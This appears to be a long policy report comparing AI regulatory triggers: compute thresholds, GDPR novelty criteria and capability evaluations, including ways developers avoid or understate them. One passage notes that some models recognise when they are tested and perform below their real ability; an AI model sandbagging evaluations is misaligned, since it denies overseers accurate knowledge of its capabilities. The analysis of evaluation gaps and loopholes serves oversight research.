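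An invented company, Tern, shows how much the connecting word matters. Tern has 40 employees, $40 million in yearly revenue and generous investors. In spring it trains a large model that proves harmless. In autumn it uses better methods to train a smaller one, and tests show that the new model gives novices real help with a known biological weapon. We can compare two possible rules, both with a compute threshold of 10^26.

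| Tern's model | Compute above 10^26 AND revenue above $500 million | Compute above 10^26 OR dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Spring: 1.2 × 10^26 operations, harmless | Not covered, because revenue is too low | Covered, because of compute |
| Autumn: 4 × 10^25 operations, dangerous | Not covered, because both figures are too low | Covered, because of capability |

The AND rule doesn't cover the dangerous model, and the OR rule covers the harmless one. If a company with $2 billion in revenue bought Tern, the AND rule would cover the spring model but still not the autumn one.

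Every model covered by the AND rule is also covered by the OR rule, because it has passed the compute threshold, which is enough by itself under the OR rule. A condition added with AND can only remove models from a law's scope. SB 1047's $100 million cost test and SB 53's revenue test are conditions of this kind, so they can spare developers a needless duty but cannot cover a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. A condition added with OR can only bring more models in. The EU AI Act works more like this, because the Commission can designate a capable model below 10^25 FLOP.

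Under an OR rule, Tern's autumn model is covered only because somebody tested it. Requiring every developer to test every model would remove the protection that a compute threshold gives small firms. The European version limits the burden on them by leaving the regulator to identify models below the threshold, though the regulator may miss some. Another solution is a filter like Heim and Koessler's, which could start at a low compute figure or a certain level of research spending.

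The choice also depends on the duty. Requiring both high compute and high revenue is reasonable for a yearly outside audit, which could cost Tern a good part of its income. That test is harder to defend for the summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, which SB 53 also requires only of large developers. Tern could release its spring model in California without publishing one, and the public could not tell from its transparency report whether the company had looked for dangerous capabilities.

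## Whether each trigger keeps tracking risk as the technology spreads and gets cheaper

Tern, the invented company, needed a third as much compute for its dangerous autumn model as for its harmless spring one because its methods had improved. Real developers' methods also improve, prices fall, and products that once seemed strange become ordinary. A trigger that singled out risky systems when legislators wrote it may therefore single out different ones a few years later.

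### When a technology stops being new

Normalisation, in which a technology becomes so common that people stop treating it as new, can end a duty under European privacy law without anyone deciding to end it. The small accountancy firm with the minute-taking software needs a DPIA only because the software's newness counts as a second criterion. Once such software is considered ordinary, the duty probably lapses, even though the recordings and the staff are the same. Normalisation mainly releases small organisations like this one from the duty, and those that adopt AI late may never assess it.

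AI is still on the ICO's list of innovative technologies, and neither that list nor the EDPB's 2026 template gives a date or a level of adoption at which a technology stops counting as innovative. The list also includes wearable devices, although shops have sold fitness trackers for more than a decade. But the ICO's rule concerns innovative use, and a firm can argue, more easily each year, that transcribing a meeting is not innovative.

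Whether AI is still novel depends on whose familiarity counts, so adoption figures alone do not settle the question. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 8% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2023 and 20% did in 2025. AI is no longer new to the world at large, which is the sense the ICO uses, but when one of the other 80% buys its first AI system, that system will still be new to everyone who works there.

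Meanwhile the risk may grow. Suppose 200 hospitals each use the note-taking software for 50,000 consultations a year, and one note in 100,000 contains an invented detail that seriously harms a patient. The software would then seriously harm 100 patients a year, compared with about one when only two hospitals used it. Total harm would have grown as the software became familiar, even though the risk per consultation stayed the same. Wide use also makes failures more likely to happen together, since one faulty update from the supplier could reach every hospital overnight.

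### What familiarity teaches

People who would let the duty lapse can reply that, after years of use, many of the consequences that once justified an assessment are known. Doctors learn which parts of a note to check, suppliers fix common errors, and regulators publish guidance. The risk per consultation may then fall fast enough to offset the wider use.

This argument is good for harms that are frequent and easy to notice, but much weaker for rare ones. If the chance of a serious error in each note is p, the chance of seeing none in N notes is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. A hospital with 3,000 clean notes can therefore be confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000, which is a hundred times the rate in the example. Each hospital in the example would see a serious case about once every two years and might not trace it to the software, so the risk would become known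 only if somebody collected the cases across hospitals.

Experience can even mislead. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the engineers knew the seals well, but they had drawn the wrong lesson from their successes. That month a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

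### Should the law mention technology at all?

Recital 15 of the GDPR says that the protection of people should be "technologically neutral" and should not depend on the techniques used, but Article 35 treats new technologies as a sign of risk.

In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Bert-Jaap Koops (2006) found that the slogan of technology neutrality covered several different aims. Some people mean that the law should regulate effects and leave the means open. Others mean that it should not favour one technology over a rival, or that its wording should survive technical change. Koops saw a conflict between lasting wording and legal certainty, because the more abstract a rule is, the harder it is to know what it requires. He advised legislators to avoid naming technologies as far as they can while still giving enough legal certainty.

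The newness trigger's phrase "new technologies" lasts because it names no specific technology, but that also means it gives managers very little guidance. The ICO's list is clear, but someone has to keep revising it as it goes out of date.

In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued that technology is a poor target for regulation because the usual reasons for having a rule, such as preventing harm or protecting rights, apply to old and new technologies alike. New technology matters to lawmakers because it changes what people can do, and existing rules may then fit badly. On this view, newness is a reason for a legislature to check its laws, but a weak reason for a permanent rule to treat an eleven-year-old scoring program more leniently than a new one.

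California's list of uses follows that reasoning, and it doesn't weaken as a technology becomes normal. The newness trigger is still useful in the first years of a technology, when nobody has the experience to write such a list. The law could use newness at first and then a permanent rule for the uses that turn out to be dangerous, but the GDPR does not require anyone to write that rule.

### A fixed date: the European rule on novel foods

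Under European food law, a food remains "novel" however familiar it becomes. Regulation 2015/2283 classifies a food as novel if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, when the first novel food law took effect, and if it belongs to one of several listed categories. A company may not sell such a food until the EU has authorised it, normally after the European Food Safety Authority has assessed its safety.

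Chia seeds show how a novelty trigger can work. People in Central America ate them for centuries, but Europeans hardly did before 1997, so EU law treated them as a novel food. The EU authorised their use in bread in 2009 and later allowed many other uses. They are now sold in ordinary supermarkets and are still legally a novel food. But because an authority has examined them and put them on a public list, any company may generally sell them under the conditions on that list without a further assessment.

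The regulation also takes account of a food's record of safe use, but not of its popularity in Europe after 1997. A company that wants to import a traditional food can use a shorter procedure if it documents at least 25 years of safe use in the customary diet of a significant number of people in a country outside the EU.

A similar date in the GDPR would keep language models in the "new" category indefinitely. The accountancy firm would need a DPIA in 2026 and in 2046, unless a regulator had cleared that kind of use for everyone. Regulators could do this under Article 35(5), which lets them publish lists of processing that needs no DPIA. The French regulator, for example, has exempted routine staff management without profiling in organisations with fewer than 250 employees. But unlike food assessments, which add to public knowledge, most DPIAs are never published, because each controller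 writes its own and has no legal duty to publish it. Regulators therefore have little evidence on which to base such lists.

The comparison with food is limited because a supplier may replace the language model behind a product several times a year, whereas a chia seed sold today is much the same as one from 2009. Foods can change too, and food law treats a food as novel if a new production process significantly changes its composition. For software, someone would have to decide which updates are significant enough to count, and a date would not help with that decision.

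### The same capability with less compute

A compute threshold doesn't stop applying as a technology becomes familiar, as a novelty trigger can, but the capability it corresponds to rises as methods improve. These gains in algorithmic efficiency let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that had never been evaluated on the same tests, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

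If that rate holds, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations will take

10^26 ÷ 6^t

after t years. The figure is 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, and it passes below 10^25 after about 15 months. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), gave a slower rate, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. The estimates make a large difference within a few years.

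| Years after a capability first takes 10^26 operations | Compute needed at a sixfold yearly gain | Compute needed if it halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

The training compute needed for the capability falls below the American threshold almost immediately on either estimate. It stays above the European threshold for 15 months on the faster estimate and a little over two years on the slower one.

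Cheaper hardware lowers training costs further. In an earlier projection, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) expected better methods and chips together to cut the cost of training a model at a given level of capability about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. It also expected the cost of the most advanced models to keep rising, leaving only a few companies at the frontier while older capabilities spread quickly.

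The table probably overstates what a small developer can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his made-up example, a design that saves 10% at 10^20 operations gives a fourfold gain at 10^25. An average measured on large models may therefore be too high for a company with a tiny budget. This matters less for the first step in the table, from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25, than for the later ones. Magic's fiftyfold saving is evidence to the contrary, since a saving that large would take about 26 months at the sixfold rate.

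### Hooker's critique and the reply to it

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed threshold was likely to fail. For example, much smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, outperformed the 2023 model Falcon 180B within a year. At roughly six operations per parameter per training token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the small Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

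Hooker also objected that developers can improve a finished model's performance without adding to its training compute. If governments insisted on thresholds, she preferred ones that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

Her examples show that a smaller model can overtake an older, larger one, but not that a smaller model is likely to be the first to reach a new and dangerous capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better methods let more people reach an existing capability, but also let the richest developers go further with the compute they already have. The developers with the most compute would therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and governments could use the time before it spreads to prepare.

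At the sixfold rate, a capability that first appears at 10^26 operations comes within reach of a developer with 10^24 after about two and a half years. At the slower rate, it takes about four and a half. A run of 10^24 operations would cost around $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. A threshold that identifies the first dangerous model is useful for giving a warning and for duties that help governments act on it, but it cannot contain the danger once hundreds of developers can build a similar model below the threshold.

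Other changes in training have since strengthened Hooker's case. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind. They compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on it with less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and the version of o1 with the most reasoning scored 77%, though it also uses more compute on each answer. They judged that using the same extra training compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

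The article also considers distillation, which the European compute count largely leaves out. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its larger "teacher" model with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation is ordinary practice, mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Regulators could respond to better pre-training by occasionally lowering the threshold. They have a harder problem when some operations contribute much more to capability than others, because the total counts them all equally.

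The joint article nevertheless defends compute for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler. It predicts that the most advanced abilities will keep appearing in models from the developers that spend the most, and argues that compute can still identify models that deserve scrutiny, provided someone periodically checks that it does.

### More models above the line

Growing budgets push more models above a fixed threshold each year, while growing efficiency has the opposite effect. Two forecasts from 2025 estimated how many models would exceed such a threshold.

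*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how much compute developers would use for training each year up to 2028 and divided it among models of different sizes, following past patterns. It repeated this with different assumptions to get a range for the number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and the length of training, then used the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how many other models would come close to that size. Epoch AI counted only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, and did not count later versions of the same base model separately.

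| Forecast | Threshold | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, by the end of 2028 | 10^25 | – | 103 to 306 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning, by the end of 2028 | 10^26 | – | 45 to 148 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI, by the start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 | 10 to 80 (cautious and aggressive scenarios) |
| Epoch AI, by the start of 2030 | 10^26 | 235 | 61 to 528 (cautious and aggressive scenarios) |

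Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted the EU's regulator to concentrate on.

So far, the number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 seems to be growing more slowly than the central forecast. Epoch AI expected ten notable models above it by the start of 2026, but according to CSIS, Epoch was tracking only three that May. The true number may be higher because some developers keep their figures secret.

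The growing number of models above the threshold is a serious problem for a regulator with twenty evaluators, but it is poor evidence that the additional models are harmless. A model that exceeds 10^25 operations in 2028 may be ordinary compared with its competitors, but better methods will make it far more capable than a model trained with the same compute in 2024. At the sixfold rate, it would match a model trained with 2024 methods and 1.3 × 10^28 operations.

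Efficiency gains and growing budgets call for opposite changes to a compute threshold. A legislator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower the threshold about sixfold a year to match efficiency gains. One who wants to watch only the few most advanced developers has to raise it as budgets grow. The case for raising it is stronger if society adapts, for example if software companies use AI to repair the flaws that an older model could exploit. Such adaptation is plausible for software, which companies can patch within days, but less plausible for biological weapons, because human vulnerability to disease can't be fixed the same way.

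### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, outsiders had to estimate the training compute of most leading models. On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed the low figures to rapid progress in methods.

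This is strong evidence that a fixed threshold can stop covering frontier models. California's law requires no transparency report for a Claude model below 10^26, however capable it is. The European threshold of 10^25 does better because it can cover models that fall well short of 10^26. The disclosure also weakens Erben and colleagues' case for raising the European threshold to 10^26, because the EU's presumption would then have missed most of the year's Claude models.

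Anthropic gave no compute total for any particular model, and "most" allows for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. One reply to the post points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the strongest models, having used more than 10^26 operations. The commenter guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. If that guess is right, California's threshold still covers the models that matter most and misses only the next tier.

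It is also unclear from the disclosure whether Anthropic's figures include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts, or to train a teacher model, which it does not. The same model could fall above or below 10^26 depending on what is counted.

The small totals are more striking given how much Anthropic spends on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serve customers. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million, a training run of 10^26 operations would take under 1% of that half-year's bill. Their price is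 low, but even at five times as much, the run would take only about 4%.

Most of the research compute therefore goes to work other than the single training run that the threshold counts for a released model. It may go into experiments, data, unreleased models or repeated attempts, but the published figures do not include a breakdown. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for looking at a developer's total spending. Anthropic would meet any plausible spending test, even in a year when it trained nothing above 10^26.

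### Compute spent when a model is used

A model's abilities can change after training ends, but its training compute is fixed. As an illustration, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. None of the regimes it compares, including the EU AI Act, imposes duties based on inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model.

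In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models different token budgets for the same tasks. For cybersecurity, it estimated an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human hours, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, with no change in training compute.

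Adding inference to the training total would not solve the problem. At two operations per parameter per token, the 100-billion-parameter example model would use about 10^19 operations to process 50 million tokens. That is roughly a millionth of its training compute, so it would barely change the total, yet a token budget of that size made the difference between two hours and 14 hours in AISI's tests. A developer also cannot know before training how much compute its customers, or a thief, will later use on a single task.

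A law could instead put duties on the companies that run models for customers. Ansari examined twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities, and commercial controls do not cover models that people run on their own machines.

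### Tests that the strongest models outgrow

A capability trigger should be the least affected by these changes, since it describes the danger itself. A model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen meets the description whether training cost $100 million or $1 million. A fixed baseline also keeps the trigger from weakening as dangerous capabilities become normal. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, which works much like the 1997 date in food law.

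The weakness is in the measurement, because tests saturate. Once the best models solve nearly everything in a test, a high score no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one. Developers have relied on low scores to argue that a model has not reached a threshold. As the tests become too easy, developers lose that evidence before anyone has shown that the danger is real.

METR's time horizon shows how this happens. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

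chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a human and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The estimate is good when the set contains many tasks that the model fails. If the model solves almost all of them, a very wide range of values for h fits the results about equally well.

By early 2026 the best models had reached that point. In its progress report for February, METR wrote that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that even an expanded set was nearly saturated. It estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper bound of 60 hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

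Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, though most models' results hardly changed. Errors in the human completion times add further uncertainty. One way of correcting for them would lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. If a regulator wrote a ten-hour horizon into law, such choices would determine whether a model crossed the threshold.

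Evaluators can write harder tasks, but this is slow. If a set has 50 tasks that each take an expert a week, timing three experts on each task takes 6,000 hours of skilled work before anyone tests a model. Models may have improved again by the time the set is ready. Studies that compare people working with and without a model give more direct evidence of danger, but they can also take months.

AISI found a different error, which comes from stopping a test after a fixed number of tokens. The limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and none completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million. The error grows over time because newer models make better use of a high token limit. For models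 released over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons (the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete) was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Falling prices can make a model more dangerous after release than its tests suggested, because a token budget that only a rich attacker could afford in 2026 may be cheap in 2028. AISI found that extra tokens helped most where a model can check its own work, as in coding and mathematics, while on a health benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens may well add less in biology, where an experiment can take weeks to show a result.

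When tests can no longer settle what a model can do, evaluators turn to evidence from inside the company. Anthropic drew on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. By the autumn METR had much better access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without access to that evidence, outsiders cannot check judgements based on it the way they can check a benchmark result by rerunning the test.

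Supporters of capability triggers can again answer that a developer in doubt should apply the safeguards anyway. Putting the burden of proof on the developer keeps the trigger safe but makes it less selective. If no test can rule out danger in the strongest models, all of them will need the safeguards, and the trigger will work much like a list of the most advanced developers. If regulators must prove the danger instead, dangerous models will escape the safeguards when tests are saturated.

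### The data that would settle these disputes

Companies already hold much of the missing evidence. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks them to start by publishing each model's training compute, which they know and could release at once. To test the compute trigger, they would also have to state which operations they counted and which capability thresholds the model had reached. Regulators could then find the smallest training run that produced a given dangerous ability in each year. If the compute used in that run fell sixfold a year, a fixed threshold would soon stop containing the ability. The threshold would still work as an early warning if new dangers kept appearing first in the largest runs.

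Settling the dispute over efficiency requires results at several scales. Davidson wants AI companies to publish more data on how they measure progress in their methods. The most useful experiment for regulators would compare old and new methods at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, because it would show how much of the improvement reaches small developers. Measuring pretraining loss alone would not be enough. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 without a matching speed-up in measures of capability, and researchers do not agree on the reason.

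The most useful figure for judging a novelty trigger would be serious harms per use, recorded over several years along with the number of uses. A duty should end once a technology is familiar if the harm rate falls quickly enough to keep total harm from rising. It would also help to compare early and late adopters of the same product. If late adopters that wrote no assessment had more incidents than those that wrote one, the duty ended too soon.

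For the capability trigger, evaluators could test at several token budgets, as AISI does, and report whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. They could also retest old models each year at budgets that have since become affordable, and compare the results with the decisions made at release. If a model passed with 2.5 million tokens but failed with 50 million, the gap would show how large a margin the original decision needed.

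## Whether developers and deployers can avoid the trigger

The companies that hold most of the missing evidence about these triggers also hold the facts that decide whether a trigger applies to them. A hospital knows what its software does with patients' data, a developer knows how many computing operations it used, and a model's testers know how hard they looked for dangerous abilities. Each of them saves time and money if the trigger doesn't apply. The triggers differ in what an organization would have to give up to reach that conclusion and in who else could check it.

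### Screening out an impact assessment

Under the GDPR, the controller judges whether its own project needs a DPIA. Suppose a small British chain of gyms buys AI software that predicts which members are about to leave. The software meets two criteria, scoring people and using innovative technology, so the ICO's list requires the gym to do a DPIA. If the manager describes the software as a routine upgrade of the membership system, only the scoring criterion remains, and the gym probably no longer has to do one. The manager may describe it this way in good faith, since the supplier may have sold it as an upgrade.

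Splitting a project has a similar effect. The gym might also want to improve its predictions by combining its records with a marketing list it has bought. Scoring and matching datasets are two separate criteria, and meeting both would usually require a DPIA even if nothing were new. But if one team screens the scoring and another screens the list, each finds only one criterion. A regulator could treat the two as one project if it learned about both.

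A controller can also do the assessment late, which puts a document on file but defeats the purpose of the assessment. By then the gym has signed a contract and trained its staff, so it is unlikely to switch to a less intrusive product. Some controllers do no assessment until a regulator asks. Chelmer Valley High School in Essex began using facial recognition for canteen payments in March 2023 without first doing a DPIA, and the ICO reprimanded it in July 2024.

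### What privacy professionals report

The best recent evidence on how organisations do these assessments comes from *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026), which is based on interviews with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. The interviewees included lawyers, consultants and data protection officers, and 19 worked in Europe.

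Half of them described a preliminary check to decide whether a full DPIA was necessary, and two criticised such checks. One said that people who do not understand a process can fill in the form wrongly and so find little or no risk. The other warned against broad yes-or-no questions. A manager asked whether a project uses personal data may say no and avoid the DPIA, but it is harder to say no when the question is about names or fingerprints.

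Five participants said organisations mostly treat the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as an afterthought. Quality control was also weak, since 12 of the 26 participants had no explicit criterion for whether a DPIA was good enough. One participant said it is very hard to know whether the answers are accurate without testing them, and that many privacy teams have nobody with auditing experience. Six said organisations do not review their assessments after finishing them. Of the 21 who discussed publication, ten said organisations keep their DPIAs private and five said organisations publish them.

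In earlier focus groups, reported in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023), practitioners similarly considered manuals and templates useful mainly for demonstrating compliance, and less useful for thinking about data protection.

These studies cannot show how often organisations avoid a DPIA. Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and the participants described practice from memory. The sample may even make compliance look better than it is, because an organisation that employs a privacy professional probably takes the duty more seriously than one that doesn't. Most participants also saw benefits in DPIAs, such as showing managers which risky activities were happening in their own organisation.

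Regulators are poorly placed to fill the gap. They can criticise a bad DPIA once they have asked for it, as the ICO did with Snap's, but an organisation that decides it does not need one has no assessment to hand over and does not have to tell anyone about its decision.

### Four ways round a compute count

To avoid a compute threshold, a developer has to do more than change what it reports. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identified four kinds of technique that make a model more capable with less training compute. All four have ordinary commercial uses, which makes it hard to tell avoidance from good engineering.

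| Technique | Counting rule that answers it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying a smaller model | The EU and California add later training to the original run | Changes by a second company: the EU's one-third rule leaves out smaller ones, and California has no such rule |
| Reusing existing models | The EU counts models whose parameters go into the new one, and private synthetic data | Training a parent model whose outputs teach the new one |
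| Expanding a model | The EU and California count the earlier training as well as the later | The total may stay below the threshold although the model matches one above it |
| Spending more computation at use | None | All of it |

American law has largely settled whether fine-tuning counts toward a compute threshold, although President Biden's executive order did not specify. Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to count every small adjustment, because developers had already published more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it used more than 15% of the original training compute.

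They derived this figure from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Since results vary by about 1% by chance, they looked for an improvement of 2%, which takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. The rule would spare almost everyone who adapts a model, but it would also create a small gap of its own. A developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 operations could add 14% and reach 1.03 × 10^26 without crossing the American threshold. SB 53 avoids this by counting all of the developer's later training.

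Model expansion is harder to address by counting compute from every training stage, because it can reduce the compute actually used. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it cuts training compute by 20% to 76%. At the upper end, a model that would otherwise take 4 × 10^25 operations takes 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold even when every stage is counted. They suggest that regulators add the saving back, which would put the adjusted figure anywhere from 1.2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25, depending on the saving assumed. They also propose allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses existing models, though they acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings. Such adjustments would require much of the judgement that a compute threshold is supposed to avoid.

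A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold by having its model use more computation per answer, but this makes each answer more expensive. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually make up for training with about 100 times less compute. That would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but a company that runs its model on a few valuable problems, including its own research, could perhaps afford it.

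A company may also be able to avoid the EU threshold by keeping its largest model out of the EU. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a 2024 law-firm note by Harned, describes a company that trains a large model, never offers it in the EU, and uses it to train a smaller one that it does sell there. The smaller model could be nearly as capable and still fall below 10^25. Harned notes that the EU can also classify a model by other indicators. The Commission can use that power to respond to all these techniques, but it has to notice the model first. The American states have no equivalent power.

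### Checking the reported figure

A developer could also report a false compute total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the rules in the EU, the UK and the former American executive order, and finds that the compute figures all come from developers. None of these regimes had set up an independent technical way to verify the figures or to find training runs that a developer had not disclosed.

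Some tools for checking compute use already exist. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover a developer's private data centre. Software can also identify AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

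Meters built into the chips would give stronger evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread enough. A regulator checking a compute total before the 2030s will therefore depend mostly on invoices, electricity bills and staff.

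Decentralised training, in which a developer trains one model across several data centres, could make those records less useful. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating developers, argued this in autumn 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. His main example was a rule requiring data centres to check the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a covered model. He argued that anyone who wants to stay anonymous could learn from such a rule exactly how to do so, by dividing the work so that no single site handles enough of it to trigger the check.

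Splitting a training run across several sites does not reduce its total compute. Four sites that each perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations perform 10^26 together, and that total is what counts under both the European and the Californian definitions. Decentralised training therefore helps a developer to hide a run but does not change whether either law applies to it. It could allow a developer to avoid a duty that depends on the size of a single site, and some of the executive order's reporting rules depended on this.

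Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who avoids the threshold gets a weaker model. That holds for developers who train with less compute, but it doesn't apply directly to those who split a run, because they use just as much. Splitting a run is hard to engineer, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters, and even the speed of light in the cables limits how fast they can do it. Hyperdimensional concedes that it may never be possible to divide a run among data centres with different owners or different chips. But leading AI companies want to train across several sites, because few places can supply enough electricity for one enormous site. If they succeed, other developers will find it easier to hide a run.

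### A low score without a lie

With capability triggers, the developer usually chooses which tests to run, how much effort to put into eliciting capabilities, and what result counts as dangerous. Each of these choices can keep a model below a threshold without the developer saying anything false.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 20% of its attempts, and the company treats 50% as the warning level. If testers allow one attempt per task, they report 20% and the model passes. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked will simply try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

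1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

so the same model fails the test at 89%. Both figures are accurate. A reader who sees only the first has no reason to suspect anything unless the report also gives the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the token budget.

Developers can elicit a model's capabilities weakly without intending to. Weak elicitation costs less and takes less time, and a team about to release a product has little reason to spend another month looking for a result that would delay it. Anthropic later disclosed that its early tests left out basic techniques. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and perform below their real ability.

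A company can also choose among ways of analysing the same results. METR's autumn estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models was about two, which is Anthropic's own threshold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Whoever picks the method could therefore honestly report that Anthropic was far below the threshold or well above it.

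### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outside reviewers examine its reasoning in unusual detail, so its case shows how much they can correct. In February 2026 the company published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support that claim. METR found that the survey of Anthropic's staff was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that the summary counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

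The decision in the next report was closer. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

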